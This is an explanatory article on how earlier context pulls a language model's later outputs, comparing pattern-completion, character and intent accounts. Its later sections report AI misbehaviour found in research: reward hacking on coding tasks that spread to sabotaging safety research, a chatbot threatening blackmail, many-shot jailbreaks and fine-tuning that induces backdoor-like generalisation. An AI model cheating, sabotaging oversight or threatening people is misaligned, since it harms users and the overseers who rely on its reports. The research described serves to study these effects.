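# How prior instructions and context pull a language model's later outputs in unintended directions

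## How earlier text shapes what a language model writes next

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to how probable it is given all the text before it. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The earlier text, called the context, includes the user's question, instructions from the company behind the product, documents, the rest of the conversation, and whatever the model has already written. Any part of the context can change what the model writes next, including parts the user never sees or has forgotten.

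### Tokens and next-token prediction

The small pieces are tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words usually take one token and rare ones several. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* gives the example of "trumpet", which is a single token, and "flugelhorn", which splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

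At each step, the model processes the whole context and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) records one such step from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as it worked through a multiple-choice physics question. When the model had to state an acceleration, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The software picked "9", and the answer became 9.8 m/s², the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. The correct option was 8.9, the result of the equation the model had written one sentence earlier.

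The software then appends the token to the text, and the model processes the longer text to get the next set of probabilities. This cycle repeats until the answer is complete. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) gives the standard formula for it. If x is the context at the start and y is an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

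The bar means "given", and ∏ means multiplying the probabilities for every position t in the answer. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5, and the second has a probability of 0.8 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The model's own earlier tokens appear alongside x on the right-hand side of the bar, so its output becomes part of its input. The model predicts the 500th token of an answer from the original request plus the 499 tokens it has already written, and the formula has no term for whether those tokens are true. The model also cannot delete any of them. After a false statement, it can only write a correction further on, and both remain in the context.

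### What the context holds

In current products, the user types only a few of the context's many parts. The context normally opens with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which users usually don't see. The conversation follows in turns, each a message from the user or the assistant. OpenAI's reference for developers gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's.

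Other material comes from outside the conversation. Many products search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the context before the model runs. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls this retrieval augmented generation. Tools such as a web search or a test run return results as text, which is also added to the context. Saved memory carries facts from one conversation to another. According to OpenAI's help pages, for instance, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

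The context window limits how much earlier text a language model can use when it writes. In several recent Claude models the limit is a million tokens, including both input and output, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace the older part with a summary.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* itemises an illustrative session with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in which a user asks for a fix to a login bug. By the time the model starts to explain the bug, its context looks like this:

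| Part of the context | Tokens | What the user's screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Nothing |
| Notes saved from earlier sessions | 680 | Nothing |
| Facts about the computer, lists of tools and skills | 850 | Nothing |
| Standing instructions from the user and the project | 2,120 | Nothing |
| The user's request | 45 | The full text |
| Four files and one search result | 7,500 | One line for each |
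| Extra rules that load along with certain files | 670 | A one-line notice |

The request accounts for 45 of about 16,000 tokens. Later in the session, a summary replaces the conversation. It keeps the user's requests, the errors and how the model fixed them, and the remaining tasks, but drops the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. From then on, the model works from the summary and treats any mistake in it as a fact about the conversation.

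A language model retains nothing between calls, and its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. The user experiences one continuous conversation, but the model processes the whole transcript again at each turn as it grows. Both companies can store the transcript on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model must still process it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input every time.

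The transcript is the model's only record of what it wrote before, and that record may be inaccurate. Anthropic notes that developers may write the earlier assistant messages, and OpenAI says only that such messages "are presumed to have been generated by the model". Researchers can therefore plant an error in an earlier assistant turn, or remove a real one, and compare what the model writes next.

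### Pretraining and post-training

A model's probabilities come from its training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model better predicts the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some way to multiply, and to continue a story, it needs some representation of what the characters want. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may add more questions, as if the document were an exam.

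Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on the subject, divides it into three parts: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns the form of a good answer from examples; preference tuning, where it is trained toward answers that a learned measure of quality rates highly; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a unit test scores its attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes a pipeline with all three. Post-training can drastically change the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but it doesn't change the procedure for generating text. The software still places the user's message in a dialogue transcript, and the model still writes the assistant's side one token at a time.

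Many current assistants are reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats their output as a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. The trace consists of tokens, so the formula above covers it, and the answer depends on everything in the trace even if the user never sees it. Products differ in whether they keep the trace for later turns. Anthropic's interface removes old thinking from the conversation for the company's older models but keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5, later Opus models and some others. When a user sends one of these newer models a tenth message, the model may therefore also receive the reasoning behind its nine earlier answers.

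### How one early word narrows the rest

Bigelow and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "Who is the current British head of state?" Suppose the model begins its answer with "The current year is". The next token could plausibly be 2021 or 2024. The model will probably answer King Charles if it samples 2024 and Queen Elizabeth if it samples 2021. In the second case, anything it adds about the length of her reign or the head on new coins will fit that answer too. All of these statements would be correct if the year were 2021, so the error comes entirely from one early token. The model would still seem quite certain to a reader who looked only at the last sentence.

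To measure how often this happens, Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a question once, then went back over the answer token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance of being chosen, they substituted it and had the model finish the answer 30 times. One question was about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At that token the model named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. The model then said she was in a film she doesn't appear in. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last.

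The frequency of these abrupt turns depended heavily on the task. They occurred in 63% of the questions that asked for the last letters of four names, 32% of the multi-step factual questions like the one about the actress, and none of the coin-flip puzzles. The samples were small, with a few dozen questions per task, because each question used around a million tokens.

Newer models write far longer chains of reasoning, which gives them room to recover from errors. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one attempt by Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, a reasoning model, at a geometry problem. The attempt runs to 67,117 characters and ends in the correct answer. At intervals, the researchers let the model finish from that point 16 times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Early on, that chance swung between 62% and 100% as the model set up the calculation, made a mistake and corrected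 it. The ten turning points identified by the paper's method all lie in the first 26% of the text. Later, the model was still often unsure which token came next, but the choice affected only the wording. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, but it complicates the story of the actress because early text had the most influence on the result, yet early errors were still reversible.

Bigelow and colleagues compare language models with human speakers. A person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by accident, is unlikely to change the story to fit the slip, whereas a language model might. They allow that a model with hidden reasoning could be an exception, since it can do some planning before its visible answer begins.

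### Three complaints and three accounts

When people say that a model did something they never asked for, they sometimes mean that it gave different answers to the same context on different runs. Much of this variation comes from the weighted random draw that selects each token, and small numerical differences in the computation add to it.

Others mean that the model followed an instruction in a way they had not foreseen. For example, a manager asks for a shorter report without mentioning that they need a particular table, and the model cuts it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns developers about a common version of this mistake, a prompt that "falsely assumes shared context".

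Earlier text can also make later answers wrong when it is out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who once mentioned being in Singapore, went home, and later asked for take-out that was still open. ChatGPT relied on the outdated memory and recommended places in Singapore, where it was 5:19 on a Sunday morning.

A single transcript seldom shows why a model gave a bad answer, because chance, the wording of the instruction and the earlier text can all contribute at once. Repeating the identical context many times shows how much of the result is chance. Rewording only the instruction shows how much depends on the wording, and removing only the earlier text shows how much that text contributed.

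There are three main accounts of why a model responds to its context in these ways. According to the first, the model is a pattern-completing tool that continues whatever regularities the context contains, including errors and habits of style, whether or not anyone wants them continued. According to the second, which Marks and colleagues defend, the model plays a character, the Assistant, and training and context shape its behaviour by supplying evidence about what that character is like. According to the third, the model is answering a request that left too much unsaid, and the result is surprising when the model fills the gaps differently from how the writer intended.

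## The view that a model is a pattern-completing tool

On the first of the three accounts, a language model is a tool for continuing text, so its users should expect more of whatever the context already contains, even if the model has no preference for it. If the last five answers were bulleted lists, the sixth will probably be one too. If a spreadsheet formula earlier in the conversation has a misplaced bracket, the next formula may repeat the mistake.

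Regularities in pretraining documents support this view. A table keeps its columns, a character keeps her name, and a careless author keeps making mistakes. A model that ignored these regularities would predict badly. Since 2020, researchers have also shown that a few examples can change what a model does, found a mechanism that does some of the copying, and proposed a formula for how the effect grows.

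### Few-shot prompting

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt held only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A few-shot prompt for translation might list "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" and then end with "apple:", so that the natural continuation is "pomme". The text in the prompt changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, an effect researchers call in-context learning.

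On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. It therefore had most of this ability without examples. Across the 42 benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores with none, so larger models made better use of the examples.

It became standard to describe these results in terms of patterns. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot examples as "a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs", and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests reading in-context learning as "a form of pattern completion".

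### The "stochastic parrots" argument

Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, drew a more critical conclusion about the same kind of system. They start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model's training data contains only the forms, so the model can learn which forms tend to go together but not what they mean. Human readers, however, interpret any text by imagining an author with beliefs and intentions, even when they know nothing about the author or when there is no author. The coherence of a model's output is therefore, in the paper's phrase, "in the eye of the beholder".

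The paper's example is text that GPT-3 produced about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. The model kept to a question-and-answer format, wrote a fluent biography of the group's leader and then added two more question-and-answer pairs. Bender and Gebru see no communicative purpose behind any of it. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data. They call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

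In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender explained that the technology is basically pattern recognition and that the patterns come from the training data. In few-shot prompting, however, the decisive pattern is in the prompt, where a user can read, edit or delete it. The user can't do anything about patterns in the training data. The parrot argument also doesn't explain how a model picks up a pattern that appears in its context but not in its training data.

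### Examples as clues to a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that a model given a few-shot prompt infers the latent concept that the examples share and continues accordingly. A latent concept is the hidden property that ties a document together. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a text that opens as a recipe usually remains one. To predict the later parts well, a model has to work out from the earlier parts what kind of document it is processing.

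Bayesian inference is the standard mathematics for this kind of guess. It starts with a prior, the probability of each concept before any evidence, and raises the probability of the concepts that would make the observed text likely. The inference is implicit because nobody programs the model to do it.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset and trained two types of network on it: transformers, the design behind current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. Both learned in context, from examples in the prompt. As in large models, the order of the examples affected the result, and in some cases the model did better with no examples at all. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore make the output worse, because a model can draw the wrong conclusion from them.

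### How an induction head copies a pattern

A year after Xie and colleagues described what a model might be computing, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. Some of these heads, which the paper calls induction heads, complete the sequence "A B … A" with "B". In small models, each induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer.

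Suppose a context contains "Ines Varga signed the lease" and later reaches the word "Ines" again. Assume for simplicity that each name is one token. The copying then works as follows:

1. At the first "Varga", the earlier head copies in information about the token just before it. The model's internal record for that position now holds both "Varga" and the fact that it came after "Ines".
2. At the second "Ines", the induction head looks back for a position whose record matches "came after Ines". It finds "Varga".
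3. The induction head raises the probability of "Varga" as the next token.

Other parts of the model also affect the probabilities, so "Varga" becomes more likely but not certain. In the same way, these heads make "sat on the mat" more likely after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice and checking which heads help to predict the second copy. Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases from the training data don't help. They also propose a looser version of the rule, in which the head matches an earlier token that is merely similar to A and promotes something similar to B. That version could apply to few-shot translation, where no line repeats an earlier one exactly.

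The evidence for a wider role came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers switched off individual heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer had a short phase when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they changed the design so that induction heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues rate its strength as medium.

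*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the switching-off test on somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted at chance level. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence that the models use induction heads to make these predictions, but the 3-billion model's remaining ability suggests that larger models also have other ways of using their context.

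### Context as accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give the most exact version of the account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat each example in the context as evidence for some concept, such as a personality trait or an unusual way of labelling sentences, and study how the probability of behaviour that fits the concept grows with the number of examples.

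They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and negative values mean less than that. The scale is convenient because Bayesian updating becomes addition:

log-odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the contribution of each additional example shrinks. Earlier measurements on language models had found diminishing returns, with the nth example contributing roughly A/n^α for some constant A. Adding the contributions from 1 to N gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). If every example counted equally, the evidence would instead grow in proportion to N.

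To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the prior log-odds are −6, γ is 1 and α is one half. The evidence then equals the square root of N.

| Matching examples (N) | Evidence (√N) | Log-odds (−6 + √N) | Probability of matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 81 | 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 144 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

The evidence grows gradually, and at a slowing rate, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The first nine examples raise it from almost nothing to 5%, a change a user could easily miss. Between the 25th and the 49th example, it climbs from 27% to 73%. At a temperature of zero, the change would look even more abrupt. The answer to a yes-or-no question would flip at about the 36th example and stay flipped, only because one probability overtakes the other at that point.

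With prior log-odds of −3 instead of −6, the crossover would come after 9 examples instead of 36. A behavior that is already close to a model's default therefore takes far fewer examples to elicit than one the model rarely shows.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, whether certain statements were something it would say. The context contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which similar questions were answered as a person with a given trait would answer them, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Across five such traits, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. In another test, the examples labelled the sentiment of sentences about finance incorrectly, according to a fixed rule, and the model learned to do the same. This took considerably more examples, but the formula again fitted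 well, with a correlation of 0.96. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, took on the traits faster, after only a few examples.

The researchers also used activation steering, which pushes a model towards or away from a trait by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. Within a moderate range, each push shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount, as if the prior had changed. The correlations come from predicting behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with constants estimated separately for each trait. They are good evidence that the curve has the right shape, but they don't show that anyone could predict the tipping point for a new trait before collecting data on it. The formula also fits averages over many contexts better than individual answers, and the trait experiments used only examples that pointed the same way, while real conversations are more mixed.

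Whether models perform Bayesian inference is still disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply starting assumptions for statistical models, reviews evidence that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires a Bayesian reasoner's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later, because if it expected its forecast to move in one direction, it should have moved it already. The effect of example order in Xie and colleagues' experiments also suggests that models aren't fully Bayesian, since an ideal reasoner who regarded the examples as interchangeable would reach the same conclusion in any order. The S-shaped curve can still describe average behaviour usefully if the underlying process is only approximately Bayesian.

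### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules out

People who call language models pattern matchers often conflate the claim that outputs depend heavily on context with the claim that a model can only rearrange what it has seen and so cannot do original work. The experiments above support the first claim well, but a proof found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026 refutes the second.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

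*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks of all 175,187 files, which depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Another version, about 76,000 lines long, also passed.

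These checks matter especially for the parrot argument. Bender and Gebru warned that people may read coherence into a text that lacks it, but a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

Claude also had no published proof to reproduce. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected in March 2026 that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which depends on a notion of multiplicity that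 is hard to reproduce for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

In an earlier episode, a model abandoned the idea it had been instructed to develop, whereas a tool that merely continued its instructions would have kept to it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had obtained a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* gives the transcript of one sub-agent, an instance of Claude that another instance had briefed to develop a particular idea. Over three and a half hours, the sub-agent found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a different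 way and reached its result by a route that was not in the brief.

A defender of the second claim could answer that Claude still recombined known patterns at a very abstract level, since Stepanov's argument is old and mathematicians already knew about theta lifts. But if "pattern matching" includes finding a connection that nobody had made, the term no longer rules out original work. Ideas about what pattern matching can't do have also changed before. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, researchers once cited the poor few-shot learning of older systems as evidence that people do more than recognise patterns, but language models then turned out to be good at few-shot learning.

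De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. Mathematicians are still working out what the new ideas are, and Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to help. But the objection is about what people gain from the proof, and it gives no reason to think that Claude was repeating something. The proof also doesn't refute Bender and Gebru's claim about communicative intent, because a correct proof doesn't show whether its source meant anything by it.

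### What the account predicts

The account predicts that errors carry over in two ways. A specific mistake, such as a wrong date, should tend to reappear because induction heads make the model more likely to repeat what followed the same words earlier. Several different mistakes should also make further mistakes more likely, because they are evidence that this is an unreliable kind of text. The wrong-label experiment comes close to showing this second effect, but its labels were wrong according to a consistent rule, and most real errors follow no rule. We therefore need separate evidence on whether repeated errors make a model less accurate in general. For both kinds of carry-over, deleting the mistake should work better than correcting it further down, since a correction leaves the mistake in the context.

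Style should be especially likely to carry over, because every answer is an example of it. The model's own answers count as much as examples the user supplies, so a habit can reinforce itself. One long answer makes a second more likely, and the two together make a third more likely. The earliest answers should have the most effect. In the invented example, the first adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05. A single request for short answers has to compete with all the earlier long ones, but we can't tell from the formula how many examples one instruction is worth.

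A model's stated opinions might appear unchanged for a long time and then shift rapidly. If a conversation contains many statements in favour of some view, and earlier answers have agreed with them, later answers should increasingly agree too. A test that finds no change after ten exchanges could therefore be a poor guide to what happens after forty. The formula depends on the number of consistent examples, not the quality of the arguments, so repetition alone should have an effect. Starting a new conversation, without the earlier text or any saved memory of it, should restore the original opinion because the weights have not changed.

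The account is weakest when a context fits more than one pattern. Five wrong answers in a row could come from a careless writer, a test with deliberate mistakes, or a lesson in which the correction comes next, and each suggests a different sixth answer. In their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues chose the concept in advance and built every example to match it. Outside such experiments, someone has to work out which pattern the model will continue. The geometry attempt by Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, which went wrong and then recovered, can be read as a familiar pattern of error and correction, but only once the outcome is known. Under the persona selection model, a language model mainly infers the speaker's character from its context, which narrows the choice of patterns.

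## Two rival views: a character, and a reader of incomplete requests

In the other two accounts, the model uses the context to infer something left unstated. In the character account it infers who is speaking, and in the intent account it infers what the user wants.

### Simulators and role play

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an early statement of the character account, distinguishes the simulator, which is the language model, from the simulacra, which are the people and things in its text. The essay compares this to physics, where the same laws apply to a rock and to a person, and the initial state determines which of them a simulation contains. For a language model, the prompt is the initial state. janus argues that a model trained only to predict can therefore simulate characters with any goals without sharing them.

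Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. A chatbot's context opens with a short description of a helpful assistant, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. But the conversation adds to this short description and can overwrite it, so a user may lead the chatbot into a different role without meaning to. After Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and AI systems that attack people are both familiar from fiction, and a conversation that starts to resemble such a story will tend to continue like one.

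Shanahan and colleagues also warn against picturing a chatbot as an actor who has studied a part. In a game of 20 questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. On this view, the model similarly keeps a range of characters open, and each new sentence rules some out. They note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and reasoning models now have a place to do so.

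### From one trait to a whole character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. The persona selection model extends the idea to post-trained models. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a language model many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training makes some far more probable, but a range of possible Assistants remains, and the conversation shifts the probabilities again.

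An invented example shows how one trait can make others more likely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to a careful Assistant and 10% to a careless one. A careful Assistant gets a date wrong in 2% of its answers, and a careless one in 18%. If the Assistant's first answer contains a wrong date, the two explanations become equally likely, because 0.9 × 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.18 both equal 0.018. The probability of a careless Assistant therefore rises from 10% to 50%.

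Suppose also that careful Assistants make a mistake in 10% of long sums and careless ones in 60%. The chance of a mistake in the next sum then rises from 15% to 35%, even though the context contains no faulty arithmetic. It rises because, in the model's training text, people who are careless with dates are often careless with sums too.

An induction head can make the same wrong date reappear, but the character account also predicts changes in behaviour that the context gave no example of, such as a higher chance of a mistake in the next sum. If the user had asked for a wrong date, perhaps for a quiz, supplying one would be no sign of carelessness, so that chance should not change.

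Marks and colleagues apply the same explanation to many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts containing a long series of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In their view, the series is overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

### Evidence that traits travel together

Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is a little further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a tiny dataset of outdated 19th-century bird names. The models then behaved as if it were the 19th century on other topics too, and could claim that the United States had 38 states. Bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but a person who uses those names probably lived when there were 38.

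Anthropic saw a similar spread when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When Anthropic explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. Claude learned to cheat in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the cheating implied about the one doing it.

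In the discussion under Marks and colleagues' post, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. The reader cited an experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model malicious in general. Most insecure code comes from badly taught programmers who mean no harm, so if the model had stayed benign, that would also have seemed to support the theory. One of the post's authors replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious or malicious rather than accidental, and that the bird names supported only one interpretation. The reader disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird result was harder to explain either way. The reader's more general point remains, that a surprising prediction made in advance would be worth much more than an explanation afterwards.

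All of these experiments changed the model's weights, but a conversation doesn't. Persona vectors connect the two cases. They are the directions along which activation steering pushes a model towards a trait such as sycophancy. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move a model along these directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the directions form early, since vectors extracted from unfinished base models still steered the finished assistant. Post-training therefore seems to work with traits that the model could already represent, as the character account requires. But this result doesn't show that a shift of character causes ordinary wrong answers.

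Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context more directly in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice, either as sample answers from the assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Gemini gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time with the documents, and 30 percentage points more often with the sample answers. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or crime, where the rates were 1.1% with the documents and 28.6% with the sample answers. The question-and-answer layout did not cause the gap, because the same pairs had no effect when the researchers labelled them as negative examples.

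The character account explains this well, because bad advice in a document is evidence about whoever wrote the document, whereas bad advice in the assistant's own voice is evidence about the Assistant. A view on which the model absorbs whatever text it reads would have trouble explaining the difference. Two other findings fit the character account less well. Telling Gemini to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%, and a model could follow that instruction without inferring anything about its own character. Several other recent models showed no gap between the two formats, so this way of spreading a trait works only on some models.

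### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Some model mistakes don't resemble those of any human character. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its hidden reasoning, answered "No", then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limits as the character's author. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too, without meaning to make the chemist ignorant. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, since any behaviour that fits no character can count as a badly written character.

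Sometimes the model stops writing the Assistant character. When a user sends Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replies with many lines of Python. In a program, that expression is a placeholder for a user's message, and the model seems to continue such a program.

A more basic question is whether anything other than the character has goals. In what Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it runs. In the router view, which lies between these two, a simple mechanism switches between characters. It might, for example, learn to keep switching until one keeps the user engaged, even though no character has that aim.

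One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating system view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would assign Claude either a task it tends to prefer or one it tends to avoid. When asked to continue the text, the model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants, the same model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues think several of the views are compatible with this result. They also think it plausible that heavier post-training will make future models less like characters, although they had not noticed such a change during 2025.

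### The model as a reader of incomplete requests

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose the intent account, which doesn't rely on a theory of character, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They are a different group from the one that tested financial advice on Gemini. They start from the premise that people describe what they want in a few words and leave out a good deal. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model fills the gaps with a plausible guess instead of asking a series of questions. Liu and colleagues call this a rational strategy, but it fails when the user wants something other than what most people would have meant by the same words.

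To state this exactly, let C be the context, R a response, and I something the user might intend. The probability of the response is the sum, over every possible intent, of the probability that the user has that intent and the model gives that response:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I, C) × P(I | C)

So far this is a rule of probability and holds for any hidden variable. Liu and colleagues then add an assumption. Once the intent is fixed, they suppose, the rest of the context makes no further difference, so P(R | I, C) reduces to P(R | I):

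P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(I | C) is inference, the probability the model implicitly gives each intent after reading the conversation. P(R | I) is execution, the probability that it would produce the response if the request were perfectly clear. Liu and colleagues hold that execution stays roughly constant for a given task, so they attribute poor performance in long conversations to inference.

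Take a user who writes "Put the guest list in alphabetical order". The user could mean by surname or by first name. Suppose a small model gives surnames a probability of 80% and sorts correctly 95% of the time once it has settled on a reading. It then produces a correct list by surname with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and a correct list by first name with probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Now suppose that 90% of people who write this sentence do mean surnames, and that a larger model has learned this and also sorts more accurately:

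| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to "by surname" | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy once it has a reading | 95% | 99% |
| Success for a user who wants surnames | 76% | 89% |
| Success for a user who wants first names | 19% | 10% |

The larger model is better at both parts of the job and gives most users better results, but it fails the unusual user more often. Adding "first names" to the request would have raised that user's chance of success to about 99%.

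The argument that scale can't solve the problem rests on missing information. If a user leaves out a requirement, no model can work it out from the context. The model falls back on what its training suggests about the average user, and a larger model only learns that average more precisely. The argument is right about the missing information, but a more capable model could also notice that the request is ambiguous and ask, or supply both lists. Liu and colleagues answer that users expect an immediate reply, but that objection concerns users' patience rather than the model's ability.

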